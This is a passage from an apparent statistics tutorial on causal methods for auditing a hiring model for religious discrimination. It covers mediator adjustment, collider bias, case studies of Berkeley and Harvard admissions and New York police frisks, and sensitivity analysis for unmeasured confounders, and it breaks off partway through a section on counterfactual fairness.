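Another option is to use a measurement of the input from before the attribute changed. VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, discusses a study of physical activity and heart disease in which body mass index could be a cause of activity, a consequence of it, or both. If the study collects data repeatedly, he suggests adjusting for body mass index from the wave before the one that measures activity. He also suggests adjusting for earlier activity, and comparing the results with those from adjusting for body mass index measured at the same time as activity.

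In the hiring example, the auditor would adjust for applicants' availability from before they became more observant. How well this works depends on how upbringing affects present availability. Suppose that past availability is −0.6U plus noise of variance 1, and that present availability equals past availability minus 0.8 for each unit of observance, plus new noise. Upbringing then affects the score only through past availability. Adjusting for past availability closes that path and gives exactly −0.4, the total effect when the score is 0.5M. Suppose instead that upbringing affects present availability separately, for example because older parents now need more help on the farm. If past availability has no effect of its own, it is only a noisy proxy for upbringing, and adjusting for it moves the estimate from −0.55 to about −0.53.

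The order in which variables were measured does not always show which are causes and which are consequences. Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, point out that obesity and physical activity both reflect habits built up over years, so even a longitudinal study may not show which came first. Even a "baseline" measurement can be a consequence. In a study of education and later changes in cognition, education may already have affected the "baseline" test if people first took it as adults.

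*Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance on well-being are selective* (2026) adjusted for 62 baseline variables, including earlier attendance and the earlier values of all 24 outcomes. It also adjusted for a further 32 variables at each wave, because health, distress and social connection can change between waves and influence later attendance, so adjusting only at baseline would have left some confounding. Earlier attendance may also affect these 32 variables, so an auditor estimating the effect of long-term observance would have to deal with both biases at every wave and could not simply add all the variables to one regression.

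### Reporting both estimates

If the data include neither upbringing nor an earlier measurement, the auditor can report estimates with and without adjustment for availability. Inoue and colleagues note that researchers sometimes recommend reporting both when the timing is unclear. Groenwold and colleagues advise against presenting only one estimate without acknowledging the uncertainty.

The true effect lies between the two estimates only if their errors have opposite signs. In the table, observance has a total effect of −0.6 throughout, and only the effects of upbringing vary.

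| Effect of upbringing on availability (d) | Effect of upbringing on the score, apart from availability (g) | M left out | M included | Is −0.6 between them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.5 | yes |
| −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.05 | −0.33 | yes |
| −0.6 | +0.6 | −0.45 | −0.07 | no |
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −0.7 | no |

When the total and indirect effects are both negative, as here, the estimates bracket the truth under two conditions:

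- Upbringing lowers the scores of observant applicants overall, so leaving availability out exaggerates the harm.
- The indirect effect that adjustment removes is larger than any exaggeration from confounding that remains, so including availability understates the harm.

The third row fails the first condition, because upbringing mostly raises scores and both estimates understate the harm. The fourth row fails the second condition, because so much confounding remains after adjustment that both estimates exaggerate the harm. The auditor cannot check either condition from the two regressions and has to argue for them from knowledge of how upbringing affects availability and the score.

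With an ordinary proxy, the true effect does not lie between the two estimates either. Adjusting for the proxy usually removes only part of the confounding bias, so both estimates err in the same direction. If an auditor mistook childhood population density for a mediator and reported the estimates with and without adjustment for it as the ends of a range, that range would exclude the true effect.

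## When adjusting for a mediator is justified

An auditor estimating the total effect of observance has good reason to leave weekend availability out of the regression. But an applicant who suspects the model of penalising religious people may want to know whether it would give a higher score to someone less observant with the same availability and schooling. That question concerns the direct effect, so the regression should include both availability and upbringing.

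The direct effect may also carry over better from one population to another. Pearl illustrates this with a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also causes clots, so the pill prevents some clots by preventing pregnancies. Its total effect varies with how many users would otherwise become pregnant, but its direct effect does not. Suppose the employer used the hiring model in a town where observant people rest on a weekday. Observance would no longer reduce weekend availability, so the total effect would shrink from −0.6 to −0.2, while the direct effect would stay at −0.2.

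### Controlled, natural and path-specific effects

There is more than one kind of direct effect, because an analyst can hold the mediator at different levels. Write Y(a, m) for the score an applicant would get with observance a and availability m, and M(a) for the availability the applicant would have with observance a. For a change in observance from 0 to 1, the definitions are:

controlled direct effect at m = average of Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)

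natural direct effect = average of Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

natural indirect effect = average of Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

The controlled direct effect is the effect of observance when every applicant's availability is set to the same value, m. The natural direct effect is the effect of observance when each applicant keeps the availability they would have at the original level of observance. Editing the observance field in an applicant's file measures the natural direct effect, because the rest of the file stays the same.

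The two are equal in the hiring example, but they can differ if the model penalises observance more heavily when availability is low. Suppose that, for applicants with an average upbringing:

score = −0.2A + 0.5M + 0.1AM

Raising observance from 0 to 1 lowers average availability from 0 to −0.8, as before.

| Effect | Availability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| controlled direct effect | +1 for everyone | −0.1 |
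| controlled direct effect | −1 for everyone | −0.3 |
| natural direct effect | stays at its level for A = 0 | −0.2 |
| natural indirect effect | moves to its level for A = 1, while observance stays at 0 | −0.4 |
| total effect | follows observance | −0.68 |

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to −0.6, while the total effect is −0.68, because the model also penalises the combination of high observance and low availability. Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. Here, the reverse change raises availability by 0.8 with observance held at 1, which adds 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 points. Subtracting this from the natural direct effect of −0.2 gives −0.2 − 0.48 = −0.68.

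An employer who plans to put everyone on the same weekend rota needs the controlled direct effect at that level of availability. The natural direct effect is more useful for judging how the model treats applicants as they are now. The coefficient from an ordinary regression that adjusts for a mediator corresponds to a controlled direct effect, according to *Adjusting for outcome risk factors in immigrant datasets*.

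A path-specific effect is the effect along some of the paths from the attribute to the score. To define it, the analyst gives the attribute its new value along the chosen arrows and its old value everywhere else. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to pulse oximeters, which tend to overestimate blood oxygen in dark-skinned patients. Doctors who rely on these readings may not notice that a patient needs help with breathing.

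Zhang and colleagues estimate how Black patients' ventilation would change if their oxygen measurements were what they would have been had the patients been white, with everything else held fixed. In two large intensive-care datasets, changing the measurements had a minimal effect on how often patients received invasive ventilation. The effect on how long ventilation lasted was more pronounced, though its size differed between the datasets. The measurements include both the oximeter reading and the more accurate blood-gas test, so these effects may reflect real differences in oxygen levels as well as oximeter errors.

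Some path-specific effects are impossible to estimate even without unmeasured common causes. Suppose low availability reduces the score directly and also leaves applicants with less shop experience, which reduces the score too. Observance also affects experience in other ways. To isolate the path from observance through availability and experience to the score, the analyst must let availability respond to observance when it affects experience but not when it affects the score directly. No applicant has both levels of availability at once, and Pearl shows that data on all the variables are not enough to recover the effect. In a linear model, the analyst can calculate the effect by multiplying the three coefficients along the path.

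### The no-confounding conditions

*Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015* explains that controlled direct effects require two conditions and natural effects require four. Here, "unadjusted" describes a variable that the analyst does not adjust for.

| Condition | A violation in the hiring example | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| no unadjusted common cause of attribute and score | rural upbringing, if the auditor lacks the school record | both |
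| no unadjusted common cause of mediator and score | owning a car, if it raises both | both |
| no unadjusted common cause of attribute and mediator | childhood farm work that affects only observance and availability | natural effects |
| no common cause of mediator and score that the attribute affects | district, if observant people move near a place of worship | natural effects |

The last condition applies even to measured variables. If district affects both availability and the score, leaving it out confounds the effect of availability, but adjusting for it removes the part of observance's effect that runs through the move. In a linear model, the auditor can avoid both errors by first estimating the effect of availability with district in the regression, then subtracting availability's contribution from each score and regressing the remainder on observance without district. The result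 is the controlled direct effect of observance.

Randomising the attribute guarantees only the conditions that concern the attribute's causes. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* notes that the mediator–outcome condition usually fails because the mediator is not randomised.

### An estimate with the wrong sign

Suppose the model also receives a measure of car ownership, V, which the auditor does not have. A car makes weekend shifts easier to reach, and the model rewards it separately. Leaving upbringing aside, the equations are:

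M = −0.8A + V + noise

score = −0.2A + 0.5M + V

V is independent of A, and V and the noise each have variance 1. Each unit of observance still lowers the score by 0.2 directly and by 0.4 through availability. Regressing the score on observance alone gives the correct total effect, −0.6.

Now add availability to the regression. Among people with the same observance, half the variation in availability comes from car ownership, so the best prediction of V is:

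V = 0.5 × (M + 0.8A) + error

Substituting this into the score equation gives:

score = −0.2A + 0.5M + 0.5M + 0.4A + error = 0.2A + M + error

The coefficient on observance is +0.2. The auditor would conclude that the model favours observant applicants, although raising anyone's observance without changing anything else in their file lowers their score by 0.2. Subtracting this coefficient from the total effect would also give an indirect effect of −0.8, twice the true size.

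Availability is a collider here, because both observance and car ownership affect it. An applicant who is one unit more observant than another would normally be 0.8 units less available. If the two are equally available, something else made up the difference, and on average car ownership accounts for half of it. The more observant applicant is thus 0.4 units higher on car ownership, which adds 0.4 points to the score. The error grows with the model's weight on car ownership. If each unit of car ownership added half a point instead of one, the coefficient on observance would be zero, and the auditor would find no penalty.

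Adjusting for car ownership as well restores the correct −0.2. Availability is still a collider, but the auditor now compares applicants with the same car ownership, so the association no longer affects the comparison. Holding every input fixed prevents this error regardless of the hidden causes, because they can affect the score only through an input. For example, if living in a suburb makes people both more available and more likely to own a car, adjusting for car ownership closes that path too. Analysts studying job performance or human decisions cannot rule out the error this way because they have no complete list of inputs.

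### Berkeley admissions in 1973

An auditor also has to decide whether a fair comparison requires people to match on a mediator. The best-known example is graduate admissions in 1973 at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) argued in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* that discrimination by admissions committees did not cause this gap.

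The six largest departments had a wider gap, admitting about 44% of men and 30% of women. But four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men. The largest difference was in department A, which admitted 82% of women and 62% of men. The two departments that admitted men at a higher rate did so by three and four percentage points. About half the men applied to the two departments with the highest admission rates, compared with 7% of the women.

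If nothing confounds the effects, these figures are enough to calculate natural direct effects with department as the mediator. The table combines the departments each sex chose with each department's admission rates for men and for women.

| | At the rates for men | At the rates for women |
|---|---|---|
| Men's choice of departments | 44% (actual) | 51% |
| Women's choice of departments | 30% | 30% (actual) |

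If each department had admitted women at the rate it admitted men, the women's overall admission rate would have stayed at 30%. If each had admitted men at the rate it admitted women, the men's overall rate would have risen by seven percentage points, mostly because of department A. The two direct effects differ because men and women applied to different departments, but neither suggests that committees favoured men.

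This conclusion depends on the mediator–outcome condition. Bickel and William Kruskal debated whether an applicant's state of residence might affect both the choice of department and the chance of admission. If it did, it would play the same role as the car in the hiring example. The figures also don't account for applicants' qualifications. If the women who applied to male-dominated departments were better qualified than the men, those departments could have discriminated against women even while admitting both at similar rates.

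Even a correct estimate of the direct effect would not show that the university treated women fairly. Bickel and his co-authors thought that education and socialisation had steered women towards crowded, poorly funded fields before they applied. If so, holding department fixed is a reasonable way to judge the committees. But if a department had discouraged women through its advertising or its treatment of earlier students, its applicants' choices would partly reflect its own conduct, and adjusting for department would remove that part of the harm. The university might also have given less money to departments that attracted women, which would lower those departments' admission rates for everyone. Comparing men and women within a department could not detect that policy.

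### The personal rating at Harvard

In a lawsuit by Students for Fair Admissions against Harvard, economists disagreed about whether to adjust for a mediator that Harvard itself had produced. The mediator was a personal rating that admissions officers gave each applicant for qualities such as likeability, courage and kindness. Asian American applicants received lower ratings than white applicants on average. Peter Arcidiacono, the plaintiff's expert, left the rating out of his preferred model of admissions, while David Card, Harvard's expert, included it.

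City Journal's *How to Detect Discrimination* shows how the estimated gap in the chance of admission between Asian American and white applicants changed with the model. A negative number means Asian American applicants had the lower chance.

| Model | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| no adjustment, all applicants | −2.10 |
| Arcidiacono's model, without the personal rating or applicants from special groups | −1.02 |
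| the same, with the special groups restored and each year modelled separately | −0.79 |
| the same, with the personal rating added | −0.38 |

The special groups are recruited athletes, children of alumni, children of staff and applicants with connections to donors. Adding the personal rating halves the gap, and Card found no statistically significant penalty in his preferred model, which also included variables such as parents' occupation.

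Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2022), in *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions*, argue that race affects Harvard's personal rating of applicants, so adjusting for the rating hides part of the penalty against Asian Americans. If such adjustment were accepted, they say, an institution could "simply create a rating to penalize the targeted group" and discriminate freely. They estimate that Asian American applicants outside the special groups would be 19% more likely to be admitted if Harvard treated them as white. These applicants had an overall admission rate of about 5%, so the increase is about one percentage point. Adding the personal rating to this model reduces the estimated penalty by less than half.

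The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2019) found a statistically significant negative association between Asian American identity and the personal rating. In Arcidiacono's model, an average Asian American applicant had a 17.8% chance of a strong rating, but would have had a 21.6% chance if race had no effect. The court thought the model probably overstated that effect, because the data did not capture the content of essays and recommendation letters. Among applicants with the second-highest academic rating, for example, 43% of white applicants had very strong recommendations, compared with 37% of Asian Americans. Leaving out the personal rating would therefore worsen omitted-variable bias. The court found models with and without the rating reasonable and considered both.

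Arcidiacono and colleagues reply that Asian American applicants were stronger on most recorded characteristics, so they were probably stronger on unrecorded ones too. That inference is uncertain. Asian Americans' academic and extracurricular ratings were higher than the recorded data predicted, which Arcidiacono attributed to unrecorded strengths. By the same reasoning, unrecorded traits can also make a different rating lower than predicted.

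The rating is also a collider if officers did mark Asian Americans down. An Asian American applicant with the same rating as a white applicant would then have had a stronger essay or interview on average, just as an observant applicant with the same availability as a non-observant one was more likely to own a car. If the committee also rewarded the essay directly, adjusting for the rating would hide even more of the penalty.

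To judge Harvard's own conduct, an analyst would ideally adjust for the essays and letters, which came from outside Harvard, but not for the rating, which Harvard's officers assigned. Without the essays and letters, the two estimates depend on opposite assumptions. If the unrecorded parts of the file favoured white applicants, −0.79 exaggerates the penalty and −0.38 may understate it. If they favoured Asian Americans, both figures probably understate it.

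*Amicus Brief Economics Professors* (2022) defended including the rating, and an appeals court upheld the trial court's decision for Harvard. The Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023. According to *The Disparate Impacts of College Admissions Policies on Asian American Applicants* (2023), it ruled on the ground that Harvard had engaged in unconstitutional racial balancing, which Harvard denied. A ruling on that ground does not settle which regression was right.

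### Adjusting only for what serves the legitimate aim

The legal scholar Ian Ayres uses the term included-variable bias for the error of adjusting for something that does not justify a difference in treatment. His example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees. Adjusting for diplomas would probably have reduced the racial gap in a regression. But the case was about whether the requirement itself was discriminatory, and the Supreme Court found that it had little relation to job performance.

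Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, relate this to two doctrines in American law as they stood in 2019. One of these, disparate treatment, concerns intentional discrimination, and the usual statistical test for it adjusts for every recorded factor except obvious proxies for the protected group. This test can miss intentional discrimination that works through a mediator. For example, lenders once refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, and adjusting for neighbourhood would hide that practice.

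Disparate impact concerns practices that harm a protected group without adequate justification, even if the harm is unintended. In employment, the justification is business necessity, so an indirect path counts as discriminatory unless the requirement serves the needs of the job. In the hiring model, the −0.4 that runs through weekend availability would count as discriminatory if the shop did not need weekend staff. The doctrine applied only in some areas, including employment and housing. Part of this legal account is out of date because it predates the 2023 Harvard ruling and describes some affirmative action in college admissions as lawful. An auditor should check the current law before using either doctrine to decide which paths count as discriminatory.

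Jung and colleagues propose risk-adjusted regression to adjust only for what bears on the decision-maker's aim. The analyst first uses all the available information to predict the relevant outcome, such as whether a borrower would repay, and then compares decisions between groups while adjusting for that prediction alone. The original variables therefore influence the comparison only as far as they predict the outcome.

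To see the difference in the hiring example, suppose the model also rewards attendance at the employer's Saturday recruitment events. Each unit of observance reduces attendance by 0.5, and the model adds 0.4 points per unit of attendance. Attendance has no bearing on job performance, which depends only on availability. With upbringing held fixed, the possible comparisons are:

| Adjusted for | Coefficient on observance |
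|---|---|
| neither input | −0.8 |
| availability and attendance | −0.2 |
| predicted job performance | −0.4 |

An estimate that adjusts for everything leaves out the 0.2 points that observant applicants lose for missing irrelevant events. An estimate that adjusts for predicted performance includes that loss but leaves out the 0.4 points that come from availability.

Ayres suggested another solution, which is to include a questionable variable but cap its coefficient at a justifiable level. Jung and colleagues describe their method, risk-adjusted regression, as a formal version of this, but the two can disagree. Suppose availability is the only mediator and its value for job performance justifies only 0.3 points per unit, instead of the 0.5 the model gives. Capping the coefficient at 0.3 would count the excess as part of the disparity, giving −0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.36. Risk-adjusted regression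 can detect a reward for an irrelevant variable, but it would miss this excess and still give −0.2, because applicants with the same predicted performance have the same availability.

Jung and colleagues applied their method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. After a stop, officers could frisk someone they believed was carrying a weapon. They frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The table gives the odds of being frisked relative to white people.

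| Adjusted for | Black people | Hispanic people |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| all recorded information | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| estimated risk of carrying a weapon | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Adjusting for all recorded information shrinks the disparity because some variables, such as "furtive movements", are associated with race but are poor predictors of weapons. Adjusting for risk increases it because the white people officers stopped were more likely to be armed, at an estimated rate of 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people.

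Jung and colleagues support this explanation with a simulation in which frisk decisions did not depend on race itself but did depend on other recorded information, some of it unrelated to risk. Adjusting for all the recorded information gave similar frisk rates across groups, correctly showing no direct effect of race. But among people with equal risk, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black people and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people as for white people. The risk-adjusted regression recovered both figures almost exactly.

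The method works best when a decision has one measurable aim. Police might argue that frisks in high-crime areas also deter crime, so Jung and colleagues tried adjusting for location, but this can reintroduce included-variable bias. They also had to estimate risk from data on the people officers frisked, who may have behaved more suspiciously than the records show. A single average can also hide disparities that change direction with risk. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than equally low-risk Black people, but the reverse was true at high risk.

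### Allowable covariates

Some researchers avoid causal claims about the attribute. In *The Target Study*, Jackson, Hsu and colleagues (2022) measure a disparity as the difference in average outcomes between groups that are alike on "allowable" covariates. For decisions such as medical treatment, these are factors that can morally justify a difference, which include clinical need but not income.

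Jackson and colleagues describe a study that researchers could carry out by sampling real people. The researchers define the eligible population and an enrolment period, then sample from each group so that the allowable covariates have the same distribution in both. They follow everyone for a set time and compare the groups' averages. The study doesn't change anyone's race or health, even hypothetically, and the other differences between the groups remain. Jackson and colleagues argue that randomising perceived race, as Greiner and Rubin propose, would balance those other differences too and therefore adjust for too much.

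In a study of blood-pressure control, age could be allowable. If Black patients are younger and younger patients control their blood pressure more easily, not adjusting for age could hide the effect of barriers such as poor access to pharmacies. Jackson and colleagues also discuss disparities that arise from who enters the population, as when both race and income affect enrolment in a health programme. Researchers usually treat this as collider bias. But if the enrolled patients are the population of interest and selection leaves the marginalised group worse off, Jackson and colleagues think the resulting difference may count as part of the disparity.

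In the hiring example, the disparity depends on which covariates are considered allowable. It is −0.9 if none are, −0.5 if only availability is, and −0.2 if both availability and upbringing are. The −0.5 figure needs no assumption about unmeasured causes when it is used to describe scores. It is the right figure for a recruiter who considers availability a fair reason for a lower score and upbringing an unfair one.

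Avoiding causal claims also limits what the auditor can conclude. In the car example, more observant applicants score 0.2 points higher than others with the same availability. The auditor can correctly report this as a disparity, but can't use it as evidence that the model rewards observance. The auditor also can't predict the effect of a new shift system from the disparity alone.

### Racial gaps in health spending

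*Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (Ou, He and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) applies a similar approach to American health spending, using survey data on 20,789 adults in 2009 and 19,508 in 2016. It defines the total disparity as the difference in spending between racial groups after adjustment for age, sex, region, marriage and family poverty. It then estimates how much the lower-spending group's spending would change if one mediator had the same distribution as in the other group. This follows VanderWeele and Robinson in changing the mediator instead of race.

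They put the mediators in an assumed causal order: socioeconomic status (income, education and employment), insurance, health behaviours and health status. The table gives their results for 2016 as ratios. For example, 1.28 means that Hispanic people's spending would rise by 28% if they had the same distribution of socioeconomic status as white people with similar background characteristics. An asterisk marks a ratio whose 95% confidence interval includes 1 (no difference).

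| | White and Black | White and Asian | White and Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total disparity | 2.08 | 2.56 | 3.37 |
| Socioeconomic status | 1.07 | 1.04* | 1.28 |
| Insurance | 1.00* | 1.00* | 1.25 |
| Smoking and exercise | 1.00* | 1.00* | 1.02* |
| Health status | 1.06* | 1.39 | 1.38 |
| Disparity with all four held equal | 1.77 | 2.03 | 1.83 |

The separate ratios do not multiply to the total, because each is calculated by changing one mediator while leaving the others as they are in the lower-spending group. Insurance mattered mainly for Hispanic people, who were the most likely to lack it. Health status had a larger ratio than socioeconomic status in two of these three comparisons, although Ou and colleagues call socioeconomic status the dominant contributor. Much of each gap remained when all four mediators were equal. This remainder could come from discrimination in care or unmeasured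 differences, and the data cannot separate the two.

Ou and colleagues calculated the ratios from the average logarithm of spending, so they are not ratios of average spending. Many people spent nothing, and the method assigned them a logarithm of zero, as if they had spent one dollar. Suppose 90% of one group and 80% of another spend $1,000 each, and everyone else spends nothing. Average spending is 12.5% higher in the first group, but this method gives a ratio of 2.0, or 3.2 if spending is recorded in cents. The total of 3.37 for white and Hispanic people therefore does not mean that white people spent more than three times as much.

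Ou and colleagues use family poverty as a proxy for childhood conditions, but their respondents are adults, whose poverty may be a consequence of race. Adjusting for it may therefore remove part of the disparity.

Medical need is usually an allowable reason for spending more, but health status is hard to classify. White people had more diagnosed disease in some comparisons, which Ou and colleagues suggest may reflect better access to screening. If so, treating recorded health as allowable would excuse part of the spending gap because Hispanic and Asian patients appeared healthier, when some of them had undiagnosed illnesses.

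## Testing whether an unmeasured common cause could overturn the result

An auditor without the school record knows that applicants one unit more observant score 0.9 points lower, but not how much of that gap comes from upbringing. The auditor can still calculate how strong the effects of upbringing would have to be for observance to have no total effect. This is a sensitivity analysis, a calculation of how an estimate would change for different assumed strengths of an unmeasured cause. Jerome Cornfield and co-authors did an early one in 1959, in the debate over smoking and lung cancer.

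The confounding bias is gk divided by the variance of observance, which is 2 in the auditor's data. If the whole gap is bias, then:

gk / 2 = −0.9

With k = 1, g must be −1.8, three times its real value of −0.6. The table gives the total effect that would remain at other strengths. The variance of observance stays at 2 because the auditor has measured it, so a larger k leaves less of that variance for other causes to explain. An asterisk marks a combination that the data rule out.

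| | g = −0.6 | g = −1.2 | g = −1.6 | g = −1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.6* | −0.5* | −0.45* |
| k = 1 | −0.6 | −0.3* | −0.1* | 0* |
| k = 1.3 | −0.51 | −0.12 | +0.14 | +0.27* |

The data rule out some combinations of k and g because they imply more variation in scores than we observe. Among equally observant applicants, the score has a variance of 0.43. With k = 1 and g = −1.8, differences in upbringing alone would give it a variance of 1.8² × 0.5 = 1.62. To eliminate the effect without exceeding the observed variance, k would have to be at least 1.26, and upbringing would then account for at least 79% of the variation in observance.

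The auditor can judge whether such a strong cause could exist by comparing it with measured causes. Suppose the model also receives age, the auditor has adjusted for it, and the figures above describe applicants of the same age. Each standard deviation of age raises observance by 0.4 and lowers the score by 0.3. An unmeasured cause with k = 1.3 would need a g of about −1.4 to eliminate the effect. It would therefore affect observance more than three times as strongly as age does, and the score more than four times as strongly.

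This comparison can mislead if the measured cause is weak. An auditor who assumed that no missing cause was stronger than age would allow for a bias of at most 0.4 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.06 and report a total effect between −0.96 and −0.84. But upbringing is at least twice as strong as age in both respects, so the true effect of −0.6 is well outside that range.

### Partial R² and the robustness value

The values of k and g depend on the scale for upbringing, and many possible common causes have no natural scale. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, avoid this problem by using partial R², the share of the remaining variation that an additional variable explains. Let R²(A) be the share of the variation in observance that the common cause explains, and R²(score) the share of the variation in scores that it explains among equally observant applicants. The size of the bias is:

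√[R²(score) × R²(A) / (1 − R²(A))] × √[Var(score given A) / Var(A)]

In the hiring example, upbringing explains half the variation in observance and 0.18 / 0.43 = 42% of the variation in scores that observance leaves unexplained. The bias is therefore √(0.42 × 0.5 / 0.5) × √(0.43 / 2) = 0.3, as before. If the regression includes other variables, every term is calculated from the variation left after adjusting for them.

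The robustness value is the share of both that a common cause would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero. It depends only on f², the variation in scores that observance explains divided by the variation it leaves unexplained:

f² = 1.62 / 0.43 = 3.77

robustness value = ½ × [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²] = 0.82

A common cause that explained less than 82% of the variation in both observance and the score could not eliminate the effect. Upbringing explains much less than that, so the auditor would correctly conclude that observance lowers the score. The robustness value of 82% does not measure how much observance lowers it, and the estimate of −0.9 still overstates the harm by half.

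Cinelli and Hazlett also recommend reporting the result for an extreme case, in which the common cause explains all the remaining variation in the outcome. To eliminate the effect, the common cause would then have to explain the same share of the variation in the attribute as the attribute explains in the outcome. In the hiring example, this share is 79%, the same limit as in the grid.

These percentages are unusually high because the score depends on only a few inputs. Cinelli and Hazlett's example is a survey of people from Darfur, in western Sudan, after government and militia attacks on their villages. After adjustment for village, sex and other characteristics, people injured in the attacks scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 index of support for peace. The t-value is 4.18 with 783 degrees of freedom, so f = 4.18 / √783 = 0.149 and the robustness value is 13.9%. A common cause that explained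 7.6% of the remaining variation in both injury and attitudes would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. If it explained all the remaining variation in attitudes, it would need to explain only 2.2% of the remaining variation in injury to eliminate the effect.

Collecting more data does not systematically raise the robustness value, because the t-value and the square root of the degrees of freedom grow together. Cinelli and Hazlett decline to set a threshold for an acceptable value. A value of 15% might be reassuring if researchers know how people came to receive a treatment, but not in a poorly controlled study where they know little about it. Few researchers report any such calculation. Of 64 papers in leading political science journals in 2017 that clearly described a non-experimental method for estimating effects, only four included a formal sensitivity analysis.

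### Choosing a benchmark

In the Darfur study, Cinelli and Hazlett use sex as a benchmark. They argue that attackers knew little about individual villagers but targeted women for sexual violence, so sex was probably the strongest influence on who suffered harm within a village. Without such an argument, an analyst could make any result look robust by choosing a weak benchmark. An unmeasured cause as strong as sex would reduce the estimated effect to 77% of its original size. A cause three times as strong would reduce it to 32% and make it statistically insignificant.

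The analyst also cannot just use the benchmark's partial R² values for the unmeasured cause. Cinelli and Hazlett show this with a simulation in which a treatment has no effect, and two independent causes, X and Z, influence the treatment and the outcome equally. The analyst measures only X, and a regression that adjusts for it estimates an effect of 0.5. X explains a third of the variation in the treatment and 10% of the variation in the outcome that the treatment does not explain. Assuming the same figures for Z would reduce the estimate only to 0.31, but adjusting for Z itself would reduce it to zero.

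One reason is that X already explains 1/3 of the variance in the treatment, so the 1/3 that Z explains is half of what remains. The other reason is that the treatment is a collider. Among people with the same treatment, those with high X tend to have low Z, which hides some of X's influence on the outcome. Cinelli and Hazlett's formulas correct for both problems and give the right answer of zero.

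The corrected formulas assume that the unmeasured cause is unrelated to the measured ones, or else apply only to the part of it that is unrelated to them. The assumption is often doubtful in an audit. For example, the region where applicants live is probably related to whether they grew up in the countryside. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) warns that earlier sensitivity methods can give wrong conclusions about robustness when measured and omitted variables are correlated.

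A mediator is a bad benchmark for an unmeasured common cause because its association with the attribute comes from the attribute's effect on it. In the hiring example, leaving weekend availability out of a regression changes the coefficient on observance by −0.4, which is the indirect effect. An auditor who assumed that upbringing was as strong as availability would allow for a bias of 0.4. But the auditor can't use this figure to judge how strongly upbringing affects observance, because it depends on how much observance reduces availability. If observance reduced availability by only 0.1, the same benchmark would suggest a bias of 0.05, while upbringing would still cause a bias of 0.3.

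The corrected formula doesn't help because it gives an impossible value. Availability explains 56% of the variation in observance, so an equally strong unmeasured cause would have to explain 0.56 / 0.44, or 128%, of the remaining variation.

### Flexible machine-learning estimators

Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extend the formula to methods that use machine learning to fit curved relationships and interactions. The bias is the product of four terms:

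bias = correlation × strength with outcome × strength with attribute × scale

The scale comes from the data, but the analyst has to make assumptions about the other three terms. The new term, the correlation, measures how closely the errors from leaving out the common cause track each other in the models of the attribute and the outcome. Suppose a hidden variable U is normally distributed with mean zero, the attribute equals U², and the outcome equals the attribute's effect plus U. U completely determines the attribute and explains the rest of the outcome, but it causes no bias because U and U² are uncorrelated. Analysts who can't justify a smaller correlation use the worst case of 1.

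For a yes-or-no attribute, the strength term measures how much more precisely the analyst could predict who has the attribute if they knew the hidden cause. An analyst can bound the bias by limiting this term alone and setting both the correlation and the strength of the hidden cause's link to the outcome to their maximum of 1.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to simulated data based on a problem at Booking.com. It estimates how much buying an extra product, such as a taxi transfer, increases the number of later accommodation bookings among customers who buy one. Customer loyalty could increase both extra purchases and later bookings, and the data measure it only partly. The estimated effect is an increase of 0.123 bookings (95% confidence interval 0.107 to 0.139), with a robustness value of 5.4%.

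Bach and colleagues then suppose that the unmeasured part of loyalty is as strong a confounder as the variables describing customers' membership accounts. The estimated effect then lies between 0.084 and 0.162, or between 0.071 and 0.176 after allowing for sampling error. Because the data are simulated, the true effect is known to be 0.070. Both ranges are correctly above zero, but even the wider one just misses the true value. In the company's real analysis, the lower bound became negative when all the measures of loyalty together were the benchmark. The analysts and subject experts judged confounding that strong to be implausible.

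Another approach describes the unmeasured common cause by a number of hidden types of people instead of shares of variation. Jun and Zincenko (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders*, argue that analysts can better judge an assumption with a clear meaning, such as the number of skill levels among workers. In a dataset on job training, a standard regression gives an effect of about 0.07. Allowing for two hidden types changes this to either 0.28 or 0.56. With three or four types, the method gives only the same wide bounds as with no limit on the number of types.

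### How hidden causes affect counterfactual fairness

Developers who train a model to be fair in a causal sense also rely on assumptions about unmeasured causes. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, calculate how far these assumptions could mislead them. They start with a predictor that is counterfactually fair in Kusner and co-authors' sense. Their first example predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and admission test scores, with race as the attribute. The calculation has three steps:

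1. Fit a causal model without hidden causes, and train a predictor on the parts of the grades and test scores that race does not explain.
2. Assume that a hidden cause makes those parts correlated by a chosen amount, and refit the causal model.
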